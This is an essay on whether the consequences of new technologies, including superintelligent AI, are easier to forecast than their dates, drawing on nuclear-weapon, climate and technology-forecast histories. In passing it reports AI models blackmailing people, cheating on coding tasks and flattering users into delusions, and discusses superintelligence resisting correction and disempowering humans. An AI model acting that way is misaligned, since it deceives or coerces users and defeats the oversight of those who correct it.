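Arbital tests the idea with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer gives a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the observer has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5%. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

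When a move surprises the observer, the two players also differ in what has probably happened, since RandomBlue has probably blundered while Deep Blue has probably seen something good that the observer missed. The observer's move probabilities don't include this link between moves and results. A person with unlimited computing power could work it out from the rules, but everyone else has to rely on knowing that Deep Blue is good at chess.

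This reasoning has limits even in games. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no machine can outplay them. A more serious limit is that the observer must know what the machine is trying to achieve. The rules of chess define a win, and IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to seek one. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict". If so, we could be sure the AI would get what it wants without knowing what it wants.

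They answer that the forecast does not depend on the particular goal. For almost any goal, they argue, a superintelligence could find a better use for the matter and energy that keep people alive, and people might also threaten it by building a rival. Arbital makes a related point with the example of an alien machine whose purpose is unknown. Someone who found superconducting cables in the machine could guess that they were there to carry electricity efficiently, because efficient transmission is useful for many purposes. So we can be more confident about an agent's methods than about its goals.

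This reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast much less like the ice cube. Adler breaks the argument into three claims: that a superintelligence built with today's techniques would have goals its makers did not intend, that it would best achieve those goals without thriving humans, and that it would be able to kill everyone. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 73% chance that all three were true. Adler doesn't share the authors' certainty, but thinks even a 1–2% chance of extinction would be an outlandishly high risk to tolerate.

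Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with chess. They argue that machines dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, which is irrelevant in most areas of life. Elsewhere, people can use AI as a tool, and many outcomes depend too much on chance for greater intelligence to help much. Chess also gives both sides fixed rules and equal pieces. In the real world, the less capable side might start with most of the resources, though the more capable side might also find options its opponent did not know existed.

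### Two confident and incompatible views

Narayanan and Kapoor also make conditional forecasts about advanced AI. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of it, a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking it, and economic change to take decades. They say this holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it.

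The two pairs' forecasts have different conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast what would follow from superintelligence, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually described. Forecasts with different conditions can both be true. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and believe people can stop a highly capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Yudkowsky and Soares believe people cannot do this once AI passes some level of ability, unless its makers have already given it the right goals. If AI passes that level, the forecasts contradict each other.

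Neither pair gives a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe theirs as a median outcome. But suppose one side gave a catastrophe a 95% chance and the other 5%. Whatever happened, one would have a Brier score of 0.0025 and the other 0.9025, for an average of about 0.45. If both had said 50%, the average would have been a better 0.25. So when experts make confident, opposite forecasts, at least some of them are too confident.

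Narayanan has since made the limits of the view more explicit. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan says the framework applies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Narayanan still doesn't expect a laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work. The disagreement is now partly about whether the trigger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares will ever occur, which a conditional forecast cannot settle.

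### What a condition removes

A general mathematical argument also seems to favour conditional forecasts. Anyone forecasting unemployment in 2040 has to consider, among many other things, whether AGI will have arrived. Someone who assumes it has arrived does not have to answer that question, so the forecast should be easier.

On average this is true. The law of total variance divides the uncertainty about a quantity *X* into two parts:

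Var(*X*) = average of Var(*X* | *E*) + variance of the mean of *X* given *E*

*E* stands for whichever answer the condition turns out to have. The first part is the uncertainty left once we know the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second part comes from not knowing which answer is right. It is a variance, so it can't be negative, and learning the answer therefore cannot increase our uncertainty on average.

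But the average can hide a large increase. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. Without it, unemployment would be about 5%, give or take a percentage point. With it, unemployment would be equally likely to be 5% or 25%, depending on whether people found other work.

| | Probability | Mean unemployment | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 80% | 5% | 1 | 1 point |
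| AGI | 20% | 15% | 100 | 10 points |
| Before we know | 100% | 7% | 36.8 | 6.1 points |

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical error in percentage points. Once we know whether AGI has arrived, the average remaining variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8. Before we know, the difference between the two means adds 0.8 × (5 − 7)² + 0.2 × (15 − 7)² = 16, for a total of 36.8. Learning whether AGI has arrived therefore removes a bit more than 40% of the variance on average. But someone who learns that it has arrived becomes less certain, and the typical error rises from 6.1 points to 10. The average reduction comes entirely from the familiar worlds without AGI.

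Conditions about advanced AI are likely to make forecasters less certain because they describe a world unlike the one forecasters know. In one study, experts who considered rapid AI progress became less certain about the economy. A forecaster can reduce the uncertainty by adding details, such as assuming that AGI arrives and that governments pay companies to keep their staff, but each added detail makes the full condition less likely to occur.

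The law shows that a forecast of unemployment in a particular year includes uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which a conditional forecast can leave out. It doesn't show whether unemployment after AGI is easier to predict than AGI's date, because it only compares what we know about unemployment before and after learning about AGI.

### Studying the mechanism beforehand

Researchers can sometimes test how something will work before it exists in its final form. Physicists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a nuclear reaction grows out of control. AI researchers can look for warning signs in weaker systems. In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list several, including cases in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.

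Forecasts of dates are harder to test than forecasts of consequences. Experiments can show that a model sometimes blackmails people, but not when an investor will lose patience or a researcher will have a good idea. This may be the best reason to expect at least some consequences to be easier to forecast than dates.

A test is useful only if later conditions resemble those of the test, and they can differ even in ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Microsoft apparently hadn't expected anyone to talk to its Bing chatbot for more than a few turns, and the chatbot behaved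 erratically in long conversations.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much larger change in conditions, from an AI too weak to kill everyone or resist correction to one that could succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before that change, and the ideas must work the first time after it. Adler compares this to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the spacecraft enters the atmosphere.

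This is meant to show that superintelligence is dangerous, but it also weakens the evidence for the forecast. If good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, bad behaviour should be weak evidence too. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they rely instead on the argument that a process nobody understands is unlikely to produce the few goals that would be good for people. In that case the forecast rests mostly on theory, and studying mechanisms in advance does little to make it an easy call.

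In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu deny that there is such a sharp divide. Some critics of their company, Mechanize, think its work will destroy the world. The essay's example is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to pass through similar intermediate stages, in which people can notice problems and fix them. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through repeated corrections.

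Each view could be right for a different speed of AI progress. If AI spent ten years in the intermediate stages, experiments would have time to catch up, but a few weeks would probably be too short. So how well people can study the mechanism in advance depends on how quickly AI passes through those stages, which is a question about timing.

### Vinge's opposite view

Vernor Vinge thought the date was easier to predict than the consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. Knowing that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for the previous 30 years, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

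Vinge was much less willing to describe what would follow. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded", and he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for the month or two after it. Science fiction writers had already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to a world they could not imagine. Vinge had once proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

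Vinge's dates have held up fairly well so far. The range has four years left, and several forecasters now expect AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts before it ends. But 25 years is a wide range, and Vinge did not give it a probability. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, thought in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Choosing Vinge's dates instead of Good's makes timing forecasts look better than they were.

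Vinge's claim about the wall has exceptions, too. In the same essay, he makes bold predictions about consequences: progress would become much faster after superhuman intelligence arrived, physically confining such an intelligence would not work, and the human era would end. But he could not foresee what kind of world would result.

Arbital starts from Vinge's problem but rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Whether a forecaster can predict what such minds would do depends on which details the forecast requires. Someone can predict that Deep Blue will win a chess game without being able to predict the final position on the board. "Humans lose control" is a forecast of that kind, while predicting what a superintelligence would build is more like predicting the final position. Since nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, Vinge's doubts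 about the second kind of forecast seem well founded.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there is a limit to how far ahead we can predict, though they put it further in the future. Their answer to what comes after the advanced AI they describe is "We do not know." They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about life in an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

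Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that technical abilities are more predictable than social effects, so they also agree with Vinge about which forecasts are easier before the wall. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about society got even the general direction wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This is one forecaster's record, judged by people whose thesis it supports, but it is consistent with MIT Technology Review's later verdict on *AI 2027*.

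### Cars, suburbs and traffic

The disagreement shrinks if we separate two kinds of consequence. A first-order effect is what a technology does for the people who use it. A second-order effect is what happens as other people and institutions respond.

| Technology | First-order effect | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | People can travel further and faster | Suburbs and traffic jams |
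| Electric motors | Factories have a more flexible source of power | New factory layouts and more independence for workers |
| Chatbots | People can get fluent answers to almost anything | AI companions and users who develop delusions |

A technology's direct effects often follow from its definition. Anyone who imagined a working car could see that it would carry people around. Suburbs were a less direct effect because they also needed cheap land, roads, home loans and families who wanted gardens. Different choices about these could have led to different cities with the same cars.

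Some second-order effects are easier to predict than others. A forecaster who assumes that most families will own a car and drive to work at the same hour can predict traffic jams with simple arithmetic, because a road can carry only so many cars an hour. The hard part is thinking to ask the question. Suburbs are harder to predict because the forecaster must predict what people will want and what governments will allow.

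Forecasts about chatbots have been wrong in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the delusions that flattering chatbots encouraged in users. Many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, but as of September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had not happened. Forecasts about society can also change what they describe. A forecast that fake videos will fool voters, for example, may fail partly because enough people believed it and became harder to fool.

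Narayanan and Kapoor consider unpredictable social effects a hallmark of powerful technologies, because these effects come from complex interactions between the technology and people. That is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts of jobs, politics or family life after AGI. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who in effect treat human extinction as something a superintelligence would cause directly. Narayanan and Kapoor think disaster would follow a long chain of decisions about how to use AI, with chances to prevent it along the way. Much of the dispute over whether extinction is easy to predict is about which description is correct.

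### Whether an undated prediction can be wrong

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares say that a prediction with no date can never fail, because its defenders can always answer that the time has not come. The complaint is fair for the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence, but that claim becomes checkable if a forecaster spreads the probability over dates. Someone who is 90% sure of an arrival within 50 years, and thinks every year equally likely, should be 82% sure that it will still arrive within that period after 25 years without one (45/55), and only 47% sure after 45 years (9/19).

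The claim that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence can be tested without a calendar date, because people could refute it by building one and surviving. The forecaster must still say how soon after it is built the deaths should come, or believers could always ask for more time. If the forecast were right, the test would kill everyone, including anyone who could record the result.

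Barnett and colleagues make a more careful version of the charge. They object that the theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence, but they do not demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. In their account, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and then argued that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

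A theory about distant events can answer this charge by predicting earlier signs. How much a sign is worth depends on how likely it was under each theory:

new odds = old odds × P(sign | theory) / P(sign | rival theory)

If a sign has a 60% chance of appearing under one theory and a 30% chance under another, seeing it doubles the odds of the first theory relative to the second. Not seeing it multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the sign has a 60% chance under both theories, it is not evidence for either.

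Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models as signs of the "alien drives" their theory predicts. They say people who think it is easy to make AI nice would not expect this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the same evidence fits a theory of human drives at least as well. They add that AI models rarely behave this way, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill everyone.

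Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour because companies train their models to seem friendly. That is reasonable, but it limits how strongly bad behaviour can support their view. If they expected some blackmail and cheating, finding it should have raised their confidence only slightly, because only a surprising sign can raise it a lot. The signs on their list would be better evidence if they had written down in advance how often each should appear, and in which models.

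Vinge's essay comes closer to this. He predicts that before superhuman intelligence arrives, automation will take over increasingly high-level work and new ideas will spread faster. He also predicts that if such intelligence is impossible, the growth of hardware performance will begin to level off in the early 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made predictions that people can check sooner. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If these predictions clearly failed, that would undermine their belief that human abilities are already near the limit in these areas, and with it part of their case that people can stay in control of AI. They admit that the predictions need careful wording, since it is unclear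 how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

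## Past forecasts that gave both a date and an effect

The early history of nuclear weapons allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, physicists and officials wrote down what one would do, and several also estimated when the first bombs would be ready. Many of the documents survive, so the comparison doesn't have to rely on the forecasters' memories.

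### What physicists expected of the bomb

Leo Szilard's warning reached President Roosevelt in a letter that Albert Einstein signed. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) thought it almost certain that physicists could achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium "in the immediate future", and they did so in December 1942. He was much less certain of the most important consequence, that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. He thought one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port but might be too heavy for an aircraft. He was too cautious about aircraft, which delivered both of the bombs the United States used in 1945. The letter only loosely fits the account on the If Anyone Builds It website, where Yudkowsky and Soares treat Szilard as somebody who saw what was coming but could not date it.

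In March 1940, two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, described the weapon in far more detail for the British government in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. They predicted that the blast would destroy the centre of a big city, that radioactive material would drift downwind and kill people several miles away, and that no shelter would protect people on a large scale. They thought the bomb probably could not be used without killing many civilians. They also foresaw deterrence, arguing that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. They gave no date for a finished weapon, though they thought separating enough uranium would take several months at best.

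Most of this was right, even though the memorandum contained a large error about how much uranium a bomb needs. A chain reaction keeps going only if a lump of uranium-235 is big enough that neutrons usually hit another nucleus before they escape. The distance a neutron travels before a hit is inversely proportional to the nucleus's "cross-section", σ, which is in effect the size of the target. The radius of the smallest explosive sphere is proportional to that distance, and its mass to the cube of the radius, so

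critical mass ∝ (1/σ)³

Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical mass of 600 grams. According to a note added in 1994, the true cross-section was about a third of the figure they used, so the mass should have been 27 (3³) times larger, or about 16 kilograms. The plant they imagined, with 100,000 separation tubes and a total output of 100 grams a day, would have needed 6 days to make 600 grams but 162 days to make 16 kilograms. The mistake made a bomb look much quicker to build but did not change the basic account of what it would do to a city.

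Their numbers for the effect were less accurate than their description. They estimated that the explosion would equal about 1,000 tons of dynamite, but the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT. They also wrote that anyone who entered the area, even days later, would be killed. That overstated the danger at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the bombs exploded high above the ground and many people went into the ruins soon afterwards.

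The British government set up the MAUD Committee in 1940 to study the idea of an atomic bomb. The committee's *MAUD report* estimated that a bomb with 25 pounds of active material would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee thought such a bomb could be ready in about two years. A draft of the report reached Washington in July 1941, and the first test took place in July 1945, so the bomb took about twice as long as predicted.

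The Hiroshima bomb was about eight times as powerful as the committee had predicted. But the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, as Szilard (1945) pointed out in *General Considerations Concerning the Atomic Bomb*. The cube root of eight is two, so measured by radius, the committee was wrong about the effect by a factor of about two, roughly the same as for the date. Neither comparison is a clean test of the forecast, because the Hiroshima bomb was not the one the committee had described, and the American project geared up only in 1942, when a prompt start might have saved about a year.

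Dates became easier to forecast once the factories were running. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* gave "about 1 August 1945" as the date when the first bomb of the simpler "gun" design should be ready. This was right almost to the day, and the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves directed the American project and was in charge of its schedule, so his forecast was partly a plan. He had less control over the physics of the other design, and he mentions earlier hopes of having that one by late spring.

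### When the Soviet Union would catch up

American officials next had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Their estimates differed enormously, although they had access to much of the same secret information. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, thought in 1944 that the Soviets could build an atomic bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves said in 1945 that it would take them twenty, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, which reports both estimates. The government's Interim Committee concluded after meeting with industrialists that the American lead in production facilities was three to ten years, according to Atomic Archive.

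*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee of University of Chicago scientists that included Szilard, came closest. The committee wrote that other countries might take three or four years from the first demonstration of the bomb to overcome the American head start. If overcoming it means building a first bomb, and the count starts at Hiroshima, the first Soviet test came 23 days after the four years ended.

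Despite the advantage of estimating later, the CIA's analysts did worse. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how their estimates changed.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1944 | Bush and Conant | in 3 or 4 years |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | in 20 years |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 3 or 4 years after the first American demonstration |
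| October 1946 | CIA | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | unchanged |

Steury writes that the projections "became more precise but less accurate". According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified papers, the analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test. The government had by then detected radioactive debris from the explosion, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

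The two groups made different assumptions about Soviet uranium. Franck and colleagues argued that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the Earth's land, probably had some large deposits, and that its physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. The CIA's analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed very little good ore. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

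The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt the surveys. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Factories can use pure calcium to extract uranium metal, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have that much ore and kept their estimate.

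They also reasoned by analogy with the American project. In June 1947 they supposed that the Soviets had, at best, a small reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their bomb about four months before then. The analogy left out captured German scientists, published information and spying, which Burr says saved the Soviets a year or two. It also left out the advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

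After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". That is roughly true of mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible. But *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Hillenkoetter's own 1948 memorandum to the president, had described that date as only "remotely possible", and the date the agency thought most probable was almost four years too late.

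The second country to build a bomb was copying something that existed, so forecasters could estimate its progress from the first country's three-year effort. The episode therefore doesn't show that dates are always unpredictable. A company that falls behind in AI may be in a similar position to the second country, since it knows what its rivals have achieved. Forecasters had no such precedent for the first bomb and have none for the first AGI.

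### The war that did not come

The Chicago scientists were also right that the United States could not keep a nuclear monopoly and that an arms race would follow. Franck and colleagues expected the race to begin in earnest no later than "the morning after" the first demonstration. In 1945 Stalin decided to push for a bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union both built large arsenals. This forecast is the best evidence in the nuclear case that consequences are predictable, because it concerned how governments would behave and not only what an explosion would do.

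Their further predictions did less well. They thought the arms race was likely to lead to a war, and that the temptation to launch a surprise attack might be overwhelming, partly because the victim would find it hard to retaliate. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Frisch and Peierls had described the deterrent effect five years earlier, so scientists who agreed about the physics disagreed about the politics. (A nuclear war could still happen, and one war would make the pessimists look much better.)

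The Chicago scientists also argued that without an international agreement, the only protection would be to disperse industry and the people of the largest cities. No effective agreement was reached, and the dispersal did not happen. Szilard suggested cities one mile wide and fifty miles long, and thought the country could afford to relocate 30 to 70 million people over ten years. This was a proposal rather than a prediction, but it shows how much the actual response differed from what seemed sensible to someone who understood the weapon.

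Both documents also got quantities wrong. The Chicago scientists thought that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. Szilard thought it more likely than not that within six years the Soviet Union would have bombs totaling 10 million tons, enough to destroy every major American city. That would be 500 bombs of the Nagasaki size. Burr writes that by the end of 1951, a few months after the six years ended, the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs it could deliver.

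Szilard's forecasts were more accurate where he gave no number. A bomb that destroyed everything within ten miles would need about a thousand times the power of one that destroyed everything within a mile, and he thought building it would take new inventions. He said that if asked to promise that nobody would do it in ten years, he would "have to decline". The United States exploded a device of about that power in November 1952.

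### Climate forecasts with the emissions corrected

Climate scientists can separate errors about an effect from errors about when its cause will arrive. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. This conditional forecast was only somewhat higher than most scientists now think likely. Arrhenius also guessed that people would take far longer to double the carbon dioxide than now seems likely. He could not have known how much coal, oil and gas the next century would burn.

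Modern climate projections combine the questions of what will happen and when. Modelers must assume a level of future emissions before they can project the temperature for a given year. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 past projections with the warming that followed. They evaluated each projection as published, and again after adjusting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. Most of the projections were close to the observed warming as published, and more were close after the adjustment.

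A simplified version of the calculation is

warming = sensitivity × forcing

where forcing is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other causes, and sensitivity is how much the temperature rises for each unit of it. Suppose that the forcing turned out to be 1.5 units and the warming 0.6 degrees, which implies a sensitivity of 0.4.

| | Assumed forcing | Sensitivity | Published forecast | Corrected forecast | Actual warming |
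|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8° | 0.6° | 0.6° |
| Model B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6° | 0.75° | 0.6° |

The published figure is an unconditional forecast of the temperature, so it can fail because the scientists misjudged the atmosphere or the economy. The corrected figure is a conditional forecast of how much warming would follow from the emissions that occurred. Model A's makers understood the climate but expected too much pollution. The correction shows that Model B's makers got the right temperature only because two errors cancelled out.

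The correction is fair because scientists can measure emissions separately from temperature, and because the model fixes the link between them in advance. A scorer who could also adjust the sensitivity could make any forecast fit. Forecasts about AI usually lack both safeguards. If *AI 2027* was wrong about jobs, someone could try to correct for AI having progressed at 75% of the predicted speed, but there is no agreed measure of progress or equation linking it to jobs.

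Climate is also well suited to conditional forecasting because the same physics applies no matter who burns the coal. A forecast of how many people a given amount of warming will displace would depend on borders, harvests and politics, so most of the uncertainty would remain after correcting for emissions.

### Scoring technology forecasts in bulk

Some researchers have scored long lists of predictions to measure how often forecasters are right, which a few famous cases can't show. One of the best-known lists comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

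Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate past technology forecasts. The ratings were roughly remarkable and came true (1), good and came true (2), not yet (3), wrong (4) and absurd (5). The middle rating is useful because it separates forecasts that may only be late from those that were wrong about what was possible. The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite television broadcast directly to homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

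About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts counted as accurate. The main question in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) is whether that is a bad result. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, which could mean that they expected 90–95 of them to come true, or only that they thought 90–95 were likely. Muehlhauser supports the first reading with a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each forecast on the main list should have had a probability above 83%. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

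The scoring was harsh in one way, because a forecast counted as accurate only if its average rating was 2 or lower. A forecast that seven experts rated 2 and the eighth rated 3 would average 2.125 and fail. Averaging also blurs the meaning of the middle rating, 3, which stood for "not yet". Four ratings of 2 and four of 4 give the same average as eight answers of "not yet". Muehlhauser agrees that averaging such ratings is technically improper, but doubts that it changes the overall picture much.

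According to Albright, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, a far higher share than for the list as a whole. *The Year 2000* therefore gives some support to people who forecast computing by extending its trends. It is weaker evidence about forecasting consequences, because most of the list concerns whether a technology would exist rather than how it would affect society.

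In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast was made, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. A related study for the US Defense Department found that extending quantitative trends predicted dates better than asking for opinions, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

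Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early. That counts against the common belief that technologists are always too optimistic about dates, and suggests that no single correction would fix their forecasts. But a technology that never arrives has no arrival date to compare with the forecast, so a tally of early and late predictions can leave out the most optimistic ones.

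Their result for computers resembles Albright's. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, and no other factor in the data explained the difference. Their scoring also required interpreting many forecasts, especially those from government documents. A scorer who already knows what happened may unintentionally choose the interpretation that fits the outcome.

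Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that both of these reviews, and another by Kott and Perconti, had many of the problems that make it hard to learn from old forecasts. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the baseline that Fye and colleagues used for random guessing, so it is hard to know how much skill their accuracy figures reflect. None of this work shows whether effects are easier to forecast than dates. To find out, researchers would need to score each forecast separately on whether the technology arrived, when it arrived, and whether it then did what the forecaster expected.

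### Radiologists after Hinton

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that AI would be better than they were at reading scans within five years, although it might take ten. He gave these dates for a capability, but his advice about training also depended on hospitals needing far fewer radiologists as a result.

Ten years later, AI can match radiologists on some kinds of scan, so the first part was at least partly right. But hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Anyone who left the profession in 2016 because they believed the predicted consequence would have made a mistake.

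One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out some procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Another reason is that hospitals may order more scans when each one takes less time. Suppose reading takes 40% of a radiologist's day and AI halves it. Each scan then needs 20% less of the radiologist's time. If the number of scans rises by 25%, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

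Hinton based his advice on AI's ability to read scans, which turned out to be a poor guide to radiologists' employment. His defenders can say that the conditional forecast is untested, because AI that is better at some scans is not better than radiologists at their whole job. Even so, his technical forecast came closer to the truth than his forecast of what would follow, which is the reverse of the pattern that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to get this kind of second-order effect wrong. The future of the profession depends on the choices of hospitals, insurers, regulators and patients, all of whom had time to adjust.

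### The predictions people remember

Muehlhauser observes that remembered predictions are a biased sample, because writers tend to pick the hits or blunders that suit their case. A list of only hits or only blunders can therefore mislead even if it describes each prediction accurately.

Selective memory can make forecasters seem much more accurate than they were. Suppose people make 1,000 bold predictions and 100 come true. If later writers remember half of the successes but only 2% of the failures, they will remember 50 successes and 18 failures. The forecasters will seem to have been right about 74% of the time, though they were right only 10% of the time.

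Forecasters who score themselves have a similar problem. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight reports accuracy of about 67% for his own and his colleagues' forecasts, and 78% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, by Kurzweil's own count. Albright's panel found a lower rate, which the blogger calls sobering. The forecasts differed in difficulty, so the gap does not prove that anyone scored themselves generously, but Albright's panel had no stake in the result.

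This bias may make consequences in particular look more predictable than they are, because a writer can quote an old description of an effect and leave out the date. For instance, people can cite I. J. Good on machines that improve themselves without mentioning that Good expected the first one before 2000. A wrong date is harder to present as correct, because anyone can check the year.

Technologies that never arrived are missing from the comparison too. Somebody in 1967 may have predicted how human hibernation would change space travel and medicine, but nobody can check that forecast because human hibernation never arrived. People can judge a forecast of a technology's effects only if the technology arrives, and they mostly look for such forecasts where the effects were important. If physicists had found that a chain reaction could not produce an explosion, few people would now read Einstein's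 letter as an example of foresight.

The same selection happens within a single person's work. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, calls the memorandum that Szilard wrote for Roosevelt in March 1945 "remarkably prescient". In the passage Byers quotes, Szilard warns that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck and detonate them later. That is still possible, but nobody has done it in more than 80 years. Scoring every forecast in a whole document, such as the Franck Report or Kahn and Wiener's list, is a better test. The Franck Report then gets credit for forecasting the arms race and the date of the Soviet bomb, but loses some for its forecast of war.

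## What experts expect AI to do to the economy and to biological risk

Old forecasts are hard to compare because different people made them about different technologies. Asking the same people how fast AI will improve and what it will then do makes comparison easier. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 colleagues did this for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished it, so the sample may be unusual in ways that nobody can measure.

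### Growth and jobs at three speeds of AI progress

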